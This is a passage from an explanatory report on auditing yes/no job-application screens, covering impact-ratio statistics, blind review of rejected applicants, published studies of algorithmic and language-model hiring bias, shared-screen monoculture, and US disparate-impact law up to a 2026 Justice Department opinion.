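The company should report both measures and the number of people in each group. For very small groups, it can replace the z-test with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly. For the 40 applicants, Fisher's test gives 53%, compared with 34% from the z-test. Fisher's test assumes that the total number of passes was fixed in advance, which is true when there are five vacancies to fill but not when anyone can pass the form. Morgan (2010), in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, notes that some researchers therefore prefer other tests for pass/fail instruments, although Fisher's test gives the fewest false alarms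 in most situations.

### Selection rates for each question

The company then repeats the calculation for every question. Because most applicants pass any single question, the ratio of pass rates can be close to 1 even when one group is rejected much more often than another. In an example from the EEOC, a rule about arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agency would count this as adverse impact because the figures came from a large national sample.

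An employer with several kinds of vacancy should also test each job separately. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed screening results from one software vendor and found that every racial group's overall ratio was above 0.8, but the ratios for some positions were well below that.

Running many tests produces false alarms. With six questions and four group comparisons for each, the company would run 24 tests and could expect about one significant result by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/24, the next with 2 × 0.05/24, and so on. Every result up to the last one that falls below its limit counts as significant. In their data, the correction cut the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants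 from 17.6% to 10.6%. They add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcement, so the company shouldn't discard a result that is significant only before the correction.

### Sending rejected applications to blind reviewers

Selection rates don't show how many of the 460 rejected applicants could have done the job. To estimate that, the company randomly selects 100 of them and 100 applicants who passed, and mixes the two groups together. Two reviewers who can't see the screen's results then judge separately whether each person meets the minimum standard for the job.

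Reviewers need to agree on that standard before they start. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), three recruitment professionals with an average of 18 years' experience gave the same three CVs different scores but ranked them in the same order. The CVs were designed to differ widely in quality, so reviewers could agree less on borderline applicants. A third reviewer can settle disagreements.

Suppose the reviewers find that 18 of the 100 rejected applicants are qualified. The 95% interval is

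0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 100)

or roughly 10% to 26%. Among all 460 rejected applicants, that would be about 83 qualified people, though the number could be anywhere from about 46 to 120.

This 18% is a share of the people the form rejected, whereas Fofanah measures wrongful rejection as a share of the qualified people. The two shares can be very different. If 60 of the 100 sampled applicants who passed are qualified, the form passed about 324 qualified people and rejected 83, or 20% of them. A stricter form that passed only 100 of the 1,000 applicants could produce the same 18% and 60% in the two samples but would have rejected 73% of the qualified people.

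Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the estimate. If they wrongly approve 10% of unqualified people and wrongly turn down 10% of qualified ones, they will report that 18% are qualified when the true figure is 10%. Most of the people they read about are unqualified, so even a low rate of wrong approvals inflates the count. The company can check by inviting the 18 people the reviewers approved to take the short stock test.

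Hiring a few of them would be even better, because the company could then see how they perform. But the guidelines don't require employers to hire anyone for such a study.

### Removing one question at a time

Random review estimates how many qualified people the form rejects, but doesn't identify the question responsible. To find out, the company reapplies the rule to the stored answers with one question left out, and reviewers judge the applicants who would now pass. The company can't do this if its software keeps only the first failed answer.

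| Question removed | New passes from the group of 600 | New passes from the group of 400 | Qualified among them | New impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 50 | 60 | 35 of 110 (32%) | 0.88 |
| Five years supervising | 30 | 30 | 10 of 60 (17%) | 0.81 |
| No long gap | 15 | 30 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 0.84 |
| Software certificate | 34 | 16 | 12 of 50 (24%) | 0.75 |
| Right to work | 12 | 8 | 0 of 20 | 0.76 |
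| Night shifts | 13 | 22 | 0 of 35 | 0.81 |

In these invented results, the degree and gap questions reject qualified people and make the groups' selection rates less equal. The certificate question also rejects qualified people, but it doesn't make the rates less equal. The night-shift question widens the difference between the groups but rejects nobody who could do the job as it stands. Removing it would improve the ratio only by sending people to interviews for work they can't do, unless swapping shifts would cover the nights just as well. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, employers should choose the less harmful of two procedures that serve their purpose about equally well.

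At the company's costs given earlier, an applicant is worth interviewing if they have at least a 20% chance of being capable, so the company should drop the degree and gap questions. The certificate result is less certain, because with only 50 people the true share who are capable could be between 12% and 36%. For the supervising question, lowering the cut-off may work better than removing the question. If 35 of the 60 new applicants have supervised for at least a year and nine of those 35 are capable, a one-year cut-off would admit a group worth interviewing.

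The table covers only the 320 people who failed exactly one question, so the sergeant, who failed two, doesn't appear in it. Suppose 30 people failed both the degree and certificate questions but no others, and eight of them are qualified. Removing both questions would admit 190 people, 55 of them qualified, which is eight more qualified people than the rows for those two questions add up to. Six questions make only 15 pairs, so the software can easily test removing each pair.

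### People missing from the data

Some people leave before they submit an answer. The EEOC doesn't count people who withdraw voluntarily as applicants when it calculates adverse impact, so the selection rates don't include a veteran who sees the certificate question and closes the page. The random review also misses this person. The company can count how many people abandon the form at each question, but that count leaves out anyone who read the advert and never opened the form. An employment office for veterans might be able to explain why its clients don't apply.

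Some applicants don't state their race or sex. In the data Bommasani and colleagues studied, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported theirs. They expect that their results understate the problem. If the warehouse company had the same share of missing answers, it would have about 400 usable records instead of 1,000, and it couldn't assume that people who leave the question blank pass at the same rate as everyone else.

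In the United States, official sources of such data are shrinking. A rule published in August 2026 ended the collection of disability information from federal contractors' applicants and employees, according to Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (2026). The EEOC has proposed ending mandatory employer reports on workforce make-up, but Foley's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) advises employers to keep collecting the data while the current rules stand.

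Small groups may not provide enough data in any single year. Under the guidelines, employers should keep collecting data until they can reach a conclusion, and may consider results over a longer period. Combining groups to get bigger numbers can hide a problem. The EEOC compares men with women and racial groups with one another, but doesn't require employers to compare, for example, Black women with White men. An auditor should make that comparison anyway if there are enough applicants.

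### Recording the route

Even complete demographic data can't show whether a form rejects people for having learned their skills in an unusual way. Employers rarely have a category for this, so they need to create one. These could work for the warehouse post:

| Route | What to record | Question to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Military service | Main experience in the armed forces | Certificate |
| Foreign education or work | Degree or main experience from abroad | Degree |
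| Self-teaching | Skill learned without a course | Degree, certificate |
| Caring or other unpaid work | Long period outside paid work | Gap |
| Change of career | Main experience in another industry | Supervising in logistics |
| Another route | The applicant's own description | Unknown in advance |

Applicants should be able to choose several routes, or none. The company could ask after they submit the form and keep the answers away from anyone making hiring decisions, since a caring break or a foreign degree can hint at a protected characteristic. If it doesn't want to ask, the blind reviewers can record the route from each CV in their sample.

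Suppose 20 of the 100 rejected applicants in the sample took one of these routes, and nine of those 20 (45%) are qualified, compared with nine of the other 80 (11%). Fisher's test puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance alone at under 0.2%.

### When to change a question and when to test again

Before it sees the results, the company should decide which ones would make it change a question, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away bad ones. It should rewrite a question before launch if a good employee fails it, or if a run of matched pairs shows candidates from one route passing and those from the other failing. After launch, it should remove or soften a question if interviewing the people it keeps out would be worth the cost. If the impact ratio is below 0.8, or there is a statistically significant gap large enough to matter, the company should look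 for the question causing it and for a fairer way to check the same ability. It should drop the question if it can't justify it by the work itself.

The tests that use employees and matched CVs need repeating whenever the screen gets a new question, cut-off or language model. Under the guidelines, employers should check selection rates at least once a year and keep collecting data on each part of the process for two years after an adverse impact has disappeared. The government may soon withdraw the guidelines, but Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring because applicants could still sue over the same disparities.

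Evidence that a question predicts performance has no fixed expiry date. The guidelines say that changes in the job and the labour market help to determine when it is out of date, so a good time to recheck it would be after the employer adopts a new stock system or a nearby army base closes. The employer can repeat the blind review every year. If two reviewers each spent three minutes on each of 200 applications, the review would take 20 hours in total and cost $800 at $40 an hour.

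## What studies have found about unequal outcomes

The warehouse company could compare its own test results with published ones, but most published research covers other kinds of screen. None of the main studies followed real applicants through a form with knockout questions. The *Hidden Workers* survey comes closest, but it recorded employers' opinions. The other studies differ in who the applicants were and in what researchers could learn about the people a screen rejected.

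| Evidence | Applicants | What researchers learn about rejected people |
|---|---|---|
| Records of software in use | Real | Their race or sex, if they gave it |
| Field experiments | Real | How some of them would have done |
| New models run on old applications | Real | An estimate of how they would have done |
| Language models given made-up CVs | Fictitious | Whether an equally good candidate passed |

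### Four million decisions from one vendor

The largest collection of real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with computer games. Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but had no right to edit or veto the results.

The games measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 current employees apart from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a cut-off of 0.5 turned the score into "recommend" or "do not recommend". On average, 42% of a position's applicants fell below the cut-off. Bommasani and colleagues treat a score below the cut-off as a rejection, because a typical position drew 2,404 applications,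 too many for anyone to read.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed, or 29 in every 100. The gaps arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model and the games don't reveal applicants' names or schools.

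Vendors' own studies often report only overall ratios. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes a study by Kassir and colleagues, who worked for the hiring platform they examined. Across about 400,000 candidates and 26 employers, they found ratios of 0.93 between Black and White candidates and 0.98 between women and men. As with pymetrics, these overall ratios could hide larger gaps in particular jobs.

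The pymetrics records are good evidence of unequal selection but little evidence of wrongful rejection. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance, so nobody knows how many of the 11,513 could have done the job. The games would not have required a degree from the sergeant, but because the models were trained on current employees, they could still have marked down someone who played differently from those employees.

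### An algorithm that picked unusual candidates

Some screening programs learn their rules from past applications instead of applying rules an employer wrote. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment in which such a program went against past hiring preferences rather than copying them.

A large company hiring software engineers trained a program on several years of applications to predict who would get a job offer. The program scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved the roughly 800 to whom it gave at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of those approved, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual human screening. The recruiters and interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

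Few studies measure wrongful rejection as directly as this one. In the second half, recruiters interviewed about 50% of the approved candidates, and roughly 20% withdrew. Recruiters rejected the remaining 30%, most often for a lack of qualifications. When the company interviewed similar candidates, 37% passed and got an offer. If the coin split the 800 approved candidates evenly, the company held about 120 extra interviews and found about 44 people who met its standard but whom its recruiters would have rejected.

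These candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those both the program and the recruiters had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill measured productivity by the lines of code they added and deleted, which is crude, although colleagues reviewed each contribution.

According to Cowgill, the program increased hiring of non-traditional candidates, and the productivity gains came from these candidates. They included women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral or no previous work experience. The March 2020 draft states this in its introduction, but its section on differences between candidates is blank, so it gives no separate figures for groups such as people without experience.

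Cowgill attributes this result to recruiters being biased but inconsistent. They usually turned down people from little-known colleges but occasionally let one through, and the program learned from how those few performed. In the paper's mathematical model, a program can't correct a bias that recruiters apply without exception. A knockout question rejects everyone who gives a disqualifying answer, so a program has no data on how those candidates would have performed.

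The experiment also suggests that reading a program's rules is a poor way to judge its effect. A program that deducts points for inexperience can still help inexperienced people if recruiters penalized inexperience more heavily. An auditor needs to compare the program with the process it replaces.

The company used the coin flip only to grant interviews, so the results support giving a second chance to people recruiters reject. They don't show what would happen if the program also rejected people recruiters wanted. The results come from one job in one location, at a company that would hire any engineer who met its standard, unlike a warehouse with a single vacancy.

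### Interviewing people to learn about them

A learning program can also make a workforce less varied. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) compared two programs using 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of the applicants based on their CVs, and 90% of the interviews led to no hire.

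The first program estimated each applicant's chance of being hired and picked those with the highest estimates. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose a program gives a typical applicant a 30% chance and adds 2 points because the company has interviewed many similar people. It gives an applicant with an unusual background a 25% chance and adds 12 points because the company has interviewed very few. A program that compares only the chances picks the typical applicant, while one that adds the bonus picks the unusual applicant, by 37 points to 32. As the company interviews more people from unusual backgrounds, the program's estimates for them become more certain and the bonus shrinks.

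| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Program without the bonus | 4.2% | 32% |
| Program with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Both programs used the same applications, but one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates among those it chose, while the other more than doubled it. Both also chose more women than the recruiters did. Whether automation excludes people thus depends on what designers build the program to optimize. The bonus lowered the share of chosen candidates who would be hired from 32% to 27%, but both figures are far above the recruiters' 10%.

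The hiring rates for the programs are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the programs selected. Li and colleagues estimated the rates by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants with similar CVs. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something in the rejected CVs that the data left out. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters had such insight, the strict ones should have picked better candidates, but the two groups' picks did equally well.

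Li and colleagues did not run a live trial. They defined success as getting hired, so if the company's interviewers preferred conventional candidates, both programs would have learned that preference. Still, for a small group of employees with performance ratings, the programs' scores seemed to predict performance better than a model of the recruiters' choices did. All the jobs required a bachelor's degree, so the study can't show how either program would treat people without one.

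A working paper by Avery and co-authors reports field evidence that the gap between men and women in completing an application narrowed when AI assessed the applicants. Showing human evaluators the AI's scores also closed a gap in their ratings that had disadvantaged women. Another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than recruiters did.

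### Language models that answer yes or no

Gao and colleagues asked fourteen models for yes/no verdicts in assessing pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model assessed 24,024 such pairs, and most also assessed 48,048 pairs that differed in sex.

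A pair shows a preference only if the model passes one candidate and rejects the other. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, passed only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. In the field experiment whose design Gao and colleagues copied, employers favoured White names by 1.6 points. The table gives results for five of the models, where positive numbers mean the model favoured White or male candidates.

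| Model | Released | Share passed in the race test | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (could be chance) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

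Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap between names or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and then improved. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one model from before 2024.

A percentage-point gap in pass rates can be harmless or serious, depending on how many candidates pass overall. GPT-3.5-turbo passed nearly everyone, so its race gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku passed only a quarter of candidates, so a sex gap of 5.80 percentage points meant men passed at about 0.79 times the rate of women, just below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

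A small average gap can also hide effects on individuals. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no race gap, yet changing only the candidate's name changed the verdict in 1,775 pairs, or 7% of the total. The Black-named candidate got the better verdict in 904 of those pairs and the White-named candidate in 871.

The employer's choice of model affected the pass rate far more than the candidate's name did. The same candidates had a 91% chance of passing with GPT-3.5-turbo and a 25% chance with Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, even though the researchers had built the profiles in the same way.

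### Larger gaps with realistic instructions

Gao and colleagues gave the models a short job posting and a neutral instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They also instructed the model in every prompt not to discriminate.

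The models showed little bias with the simple prompts, but with the realistic ones, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025 or earlier. If an employer tests a model with a plain prompt and then adds a page about company culture, the test results may no longer apply.

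In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to indicate Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to indicate White ones. The models still treated the two groups differently. When the researchers asked models to explain their decisions, the explanations gave no sign of bias.

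Karvonen and Marks then changed the models. Some numerical patterns inside a language model correlate with race or sex. The researchers found each pattern by comparing the average numbers for the two groups, then set every candidate's value for that pattern to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it without the vendor's help.

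### Why the audits disagree

Other audits reach different conclusions about who benefits.

| Audit | How the candidates differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Names | No race gap or a small one favouring Black names, except in the 2023 model |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names or colleges | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| An and colleagues | Race and sex, with equal qualifications | Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men |
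| Wilson and Caliskan | Names | White names preferred in 85% of tests |
| Anzenberg and colleagues | Real people, with names hidden | Lowest racial impact ratio between 0.64 and 0.81 |

VoxDev's *AI in hiring* presents the 2025 experiment by An and colleagues, and *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites the 2024 result of Wilson and Caliskan. The audits used different models, prompts and jobs, and some used scores while others used yes/no answers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so an employer can't safely assume its screen favours one group or the other.

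Studies that report a "race gap" also don't always compare the same groups. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had models score roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs, then compared the lowest-scoring racial group with the highest. For GPT-4o, those groups were Native American and Asian candidates, and the ratio was 0.77. The ratio between Black and White candidates was 0.96, much closer to what Gao and colleagues found.

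Real candidates also differ in ways other than race, so these gaps may partly reflect their qualifications. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, whose hiring model did best in the comparison, with a lowest racial ratio of 0.957. Their accuracy test checked whether a model's results matched past hiring decisions, and Eightfold had trained its model on such decisions.

A screen can also appear fair because it doesn't differentiate between candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* audited eight AI platforms, and several that showed little bias failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Castleman and colleagues point out that many studies look for bias in language models' hiring decisions, but few check whether those decisions are valid.

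### What changing a name cannot reveal

Suppose an employer screens applicants only by asking whether they have a degree, and 60% of one group's applicants have one but only 40% of another's do. The impact ratio is 0.67. An auditor then writes 1,000 CVs and tests each one with a name from the first group and then a name from the second. Both versions of a CV have the same answer to the degree question, so the auditor finds no gap in any of the 1,000 pairs.

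Name tests, which compare equal records under different names, are a sound way to look for one kind of discrimination, in which a screen treats equal records unequally. Knockout questions about employment gaps, certificates or years of experience treat equal records equally by design, so name tests can't detect the unequal outcomes these questions produce. For example, a sergeant called Greg and a sergeant called Jamal both fail the certificate question. The test correctly shows that the name made no difference, but it doesn't show that the question rejects sergeants, or that one group has more people with employment gaps than another.

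An auditor therefore has to vary the career as well as the name. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with the freelance programmers' profiles described earlier. On average, names had a small effect, much smaller than the penalty for too little experience, so a test that changed only the names would have made the model look almost harmless. The researchers also found that the same qualifications could count for more or less depending on the candidate's apparent sex and ethnic origin, which an auditor would miss by testing names and careers separately.

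*PopResume* (2026) proposes a way to split a gap between groups into the part that comes from job-relevant qualifications and the part that comes from details that merely hint at race or sex. A gap that arises because fewer women than men hold a licence the job requires belongs to the first part, while one that arises because the screen marks down members of a women's sports club belongs to the second. The method depends on a careful job analysis to decide which qualifications are relevant. If the employer counts an unnecessary degree as relevant, the method will classify the harm it does as legitimate.

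### One screen used by many employers

Each study so far has looked at whether a screen treats applicants unequally within one job, but the harm to an individual also depends on what other employers do. Suppose the 40 capable warehouse applicants each apply to ten companies, and every company's screen rejects 16 of the 40, as in the first example. In one case, all ten companies use copies of the same screen. In the other, each company's errors are independent of the rest.

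| | Ten identical screens | Ten independent screens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in 400 applications | 160 | About 160 |
| Chance that a given capable person fails all ten | 40% | 0.01% |
| Capable people rejected everywhere, out of 40 | 16 | Almost certainly none |
| Capable people accepted everywhere, out of 40 | 24 | Probably none |

Suppose 40 capable people apply to ten companies, and each company's screen wrongly rejects 16 of them. Identical screens reject the same 16 people everywhere. Independent screens make the same number of errors, but a capable person has about a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.4¹⁰) of failing all ten. No company could detect the difference in its own records, because each one rejects 16 capable applicants either way.

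The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary hiring rule can become a serious wrong when a whole industry uses it, because it then shuts an applicant out of the industry, rather than a single job, for no good reason. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Kathleen Creel* extends the concern to different models that share training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) supports this with experiments in which sharing training data made outcomes more alike. The results were less clear for models built on the same general-purpose model.

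In pymetrics' records of real applicants, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. Employers rarely used exactly the same model, but pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could affect every application in that period.

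Bommasani and colleagues then looked at the field experiment that Gao and colleagues had copied, in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra repeated rejections may come from employers using a single vendor.

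This comparison is limited because the field experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten careful employers acting independently would each rightly reject someone who couldn't do the work. The excess in the pymetrics data therefore combines any shared errors with real differences between people, and the study can't separate the two.

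A simulation by Bommasani and colleagues gave a more hopeful result. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers also looked at jobs similar to those each person had chosen. An applicant would need to apply to 25 of these to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

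Sharing a screen can also leave employers with worse hires. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models companies that take turns hiring the best remaining candidate according to either a shared ranking or a less accurate one of their own. A company that adopts the shared ranking alone benefits from its greater accuracy. But when every company adopts it, the overall quality of their hires can fall because they all share its mistakes.

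Yes/no screens can have the same effect even when employers use different vendors, if they ask the same question. About 76% of job adverts for logisticians require a bachelor's degree, according to the Burning Glass figures given earlier. If each employer enforced that with a knockout question, a person without a degree who applied to ten of these jobs at random would be rejected from seven or eight, on average, by that question alone. The other two or three employers could still reject the person for lacking a certificate. Repeated rejections of this kind are also harder to trace to anyone than rejections by a single vendor's software, such as the screening tools at issue in the lawsuit Mobley v. Workday.

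### Evidence on particular groups

The studies above mostly compare applicants by race and sex. There is less evidence about other groups that a yes/no screen may reject, and most of it is indirect.

| Group | Nearest evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carers | A UK field experiment on CVs with gaps, read by people | How often software rejects carers who could do the job |
| Veterans | Tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes | Whether a screen recognises equivalent military work |
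| Immigrants | Profiles with Arabic names | How a screen treats foreign degrees and employers |
| Older applicants | Field experiments that signal age on a CV | Whether cut-offs and date questions reject them more often |
| Disabled applicants | An audit of language models | How knockout questions and timed games affect them |

The evidence is strongest for carers, because the UK experiment directly measured a penalty for an employment gap. *BiasLab* reports that research on employment gaps focuses on hiring stigma and lost pay, and cites a wage penalty of up to 31% for mothers returning to work. Lower pay suggests that employers value these workers less, but it doesn't measure how many were screened out by an application form.

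Li and colleagues had data on whether applicants had served in the armed forces or attended a community college, but their main results concern race, ethnicity and sex. Even comparing veterans' and civilians' pass rates would only partly show how a screen treats veterans, because the two groups may have done different work.

Hoffmann and colleagues used Arabic names in their profiles to test reactions to ethnic origin, which is only part of what an immigrant faces. A candidate with a foreign degree might fail the warehouse form's first question even if their name is familiar, whereas a foreign name would not stop someone with a domestic degree from passing it.

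Age is easier to study because researchers can suggest it with a date. Only some of the CVs sent to the 108 US companies made the applicant seem over 40. *Fairness Is Not Enough* also describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from an audit of age discrimination. They found that the usual repair, equalizing success rates across age groups in the data, could create an "illusion of fairness" and so may hide a problem.

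Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 audit by Kamruzzaman and Kim, which found that language models were biased against candidates with disabilities. The pymetrics study reports applicants' race, sex and country but not disability. A game that measures processing speed could screen out someone whose condition slows their hands, even for a job that involves no fast typing, and the published results wouldn't show it.

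Companies that run applicant tracking systems could fill part of this gap without a new experiment, because their records often cover many employers. With applicants' consent and a record of their route into the work, a researcher could count how often veterans or carers fail each question, and how often the same person fails it at multiple employers.

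## What the law requires

The law doesn't require employers to find every capable applicant, but discrimination law applies when a yes/no screen shuts out members of a protected group, whether a clerk, a paper form or a program applies the rule. Newer laws on automated decisions add audits, notices and rights to human review. Several cover only software that generates its own rules, so they don't apply to a plain knockout question.

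### The diploma rule at Duke Power

The leading US case, against the Duke Power Company, began with a yes/no requirement. According to a later U.S. Supreme Court decision, *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982), the company restricted its Black employees to the labour department before Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. From 1965, employees who wanted to leave that department needed a high school diploma or passing grades on two aptitude tests, and new recruits to any other department needed both.

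In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court struck down the company's high school diploma and aptitude test requirements. They excluded a disproportionate number of Black workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that good intentions do not make such requirements lawful.

Griggs protects candidates with non-standard experience only indirectly. A Black worker who had left school early and learned the trade on the job could challenge the company's diploma rule because it excluded Black workers more often than White workers. A White colleague with the same history could not bring that claim, although both would have benefited if the company had dropped the rule.

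### Three steps of proof

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim that goes to trial has three steps. The applicant must prove that a particular practice causes a disparate impact based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

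Suppose a rejected applicant sues the warehouse company over its degree question, and the two groups in the invented test results differ by race. Dropping the question raised the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.88, which would help the applicant with the first step. The company would struggle with the second step, because its job analysis found no task that requires a degree. Even if a court accepted the question, the applicant could propose a short writing exercise in its place.

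Title VII does not require an employer to justify a question that has no disparate impact. If the degree question rejected both groups at the same rate, the company could keep it, even if it rejected many capable people.

Knockout questions are easy to challenge with this kind of claim, because an applicant can identify one rule and count the people it rejects. With a points rule, no single answer decides the outcome. The 1991 law lets an applicant challenge a process as a whole if nobody can separate its parts for analysis, so a claim against a points rule might have to challenge the total score.

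### A balanced result is no defence

In Teal, four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent, they had to pass a written test, and all four failed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted in the end | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

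The state made the promotions about a month before the trial, under what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme. It then argued that the final result, which favoured Black candidates, was a complete defence. The Supreme Court rejected that argument five to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that an employer can't make up for denying it to some Black employees by treating others well.

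The justices held that the state had to show the test measured skills a supervisor needs. They did not rule that the test was bad. The four plaintiffs had spent nearly two years doing the work, which is better evidence of ability than most applicants can offer, but their claim depended on the difference between Black and White pass rates.

Under Connecticut v. Teal, if a warehouse company's screening question about employment gaps rejects more women than men, the company can't defend the question by interviewing extra women from among those who passed it.

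### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. The office, a part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued the opinion on 9 June 2026 at the request of EEOC chair Andrea Lucas. It concluded that the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional.

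The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the constitutional rule that government may not discriminate by race or press others to do so. It argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that could lose a lawsuit over statistics alone has a reason to adjust its results by race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam after White firefighters outperformed others on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was discrimination. The Office concludes that, to avoid such pressure, disparate-impact claims should succeed only where the facts suggest that an employer probably meant to discriminate. It takes this test from Louisiana v. Callais, a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting rights.

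| Step | The 1991 law | The Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The applicant proves that a particular practice causes the disparity | The same, with specific facts needed from the first court filing |
| Justification | The employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | Requirements are presumptively job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones fail |
| Alternative | The applicant proves that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative | The alternative must also match the original on cost and other burdens |

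On this reading, the warehouse company would probably keep its degree question. It could argue that a degree signals persistence and basic skills, and that a validity of 0.10 is low but not zero. The writing exercise would fail as an alternative if marking it cost more than reading a yes-or-no answer.

The opinion lists high school graduation requirements and aptitude tests among the practices it presumes to be job-related, although the Court struck down both kinds of requirement in Griggs. The Office of Legal Counsel attributes that decision to Duke Power's history. The company had segregated jobs and facilities, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, so there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That history is real, but the justices decided the case on the premise that nobody had proved such intent.

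### The case against the opinion

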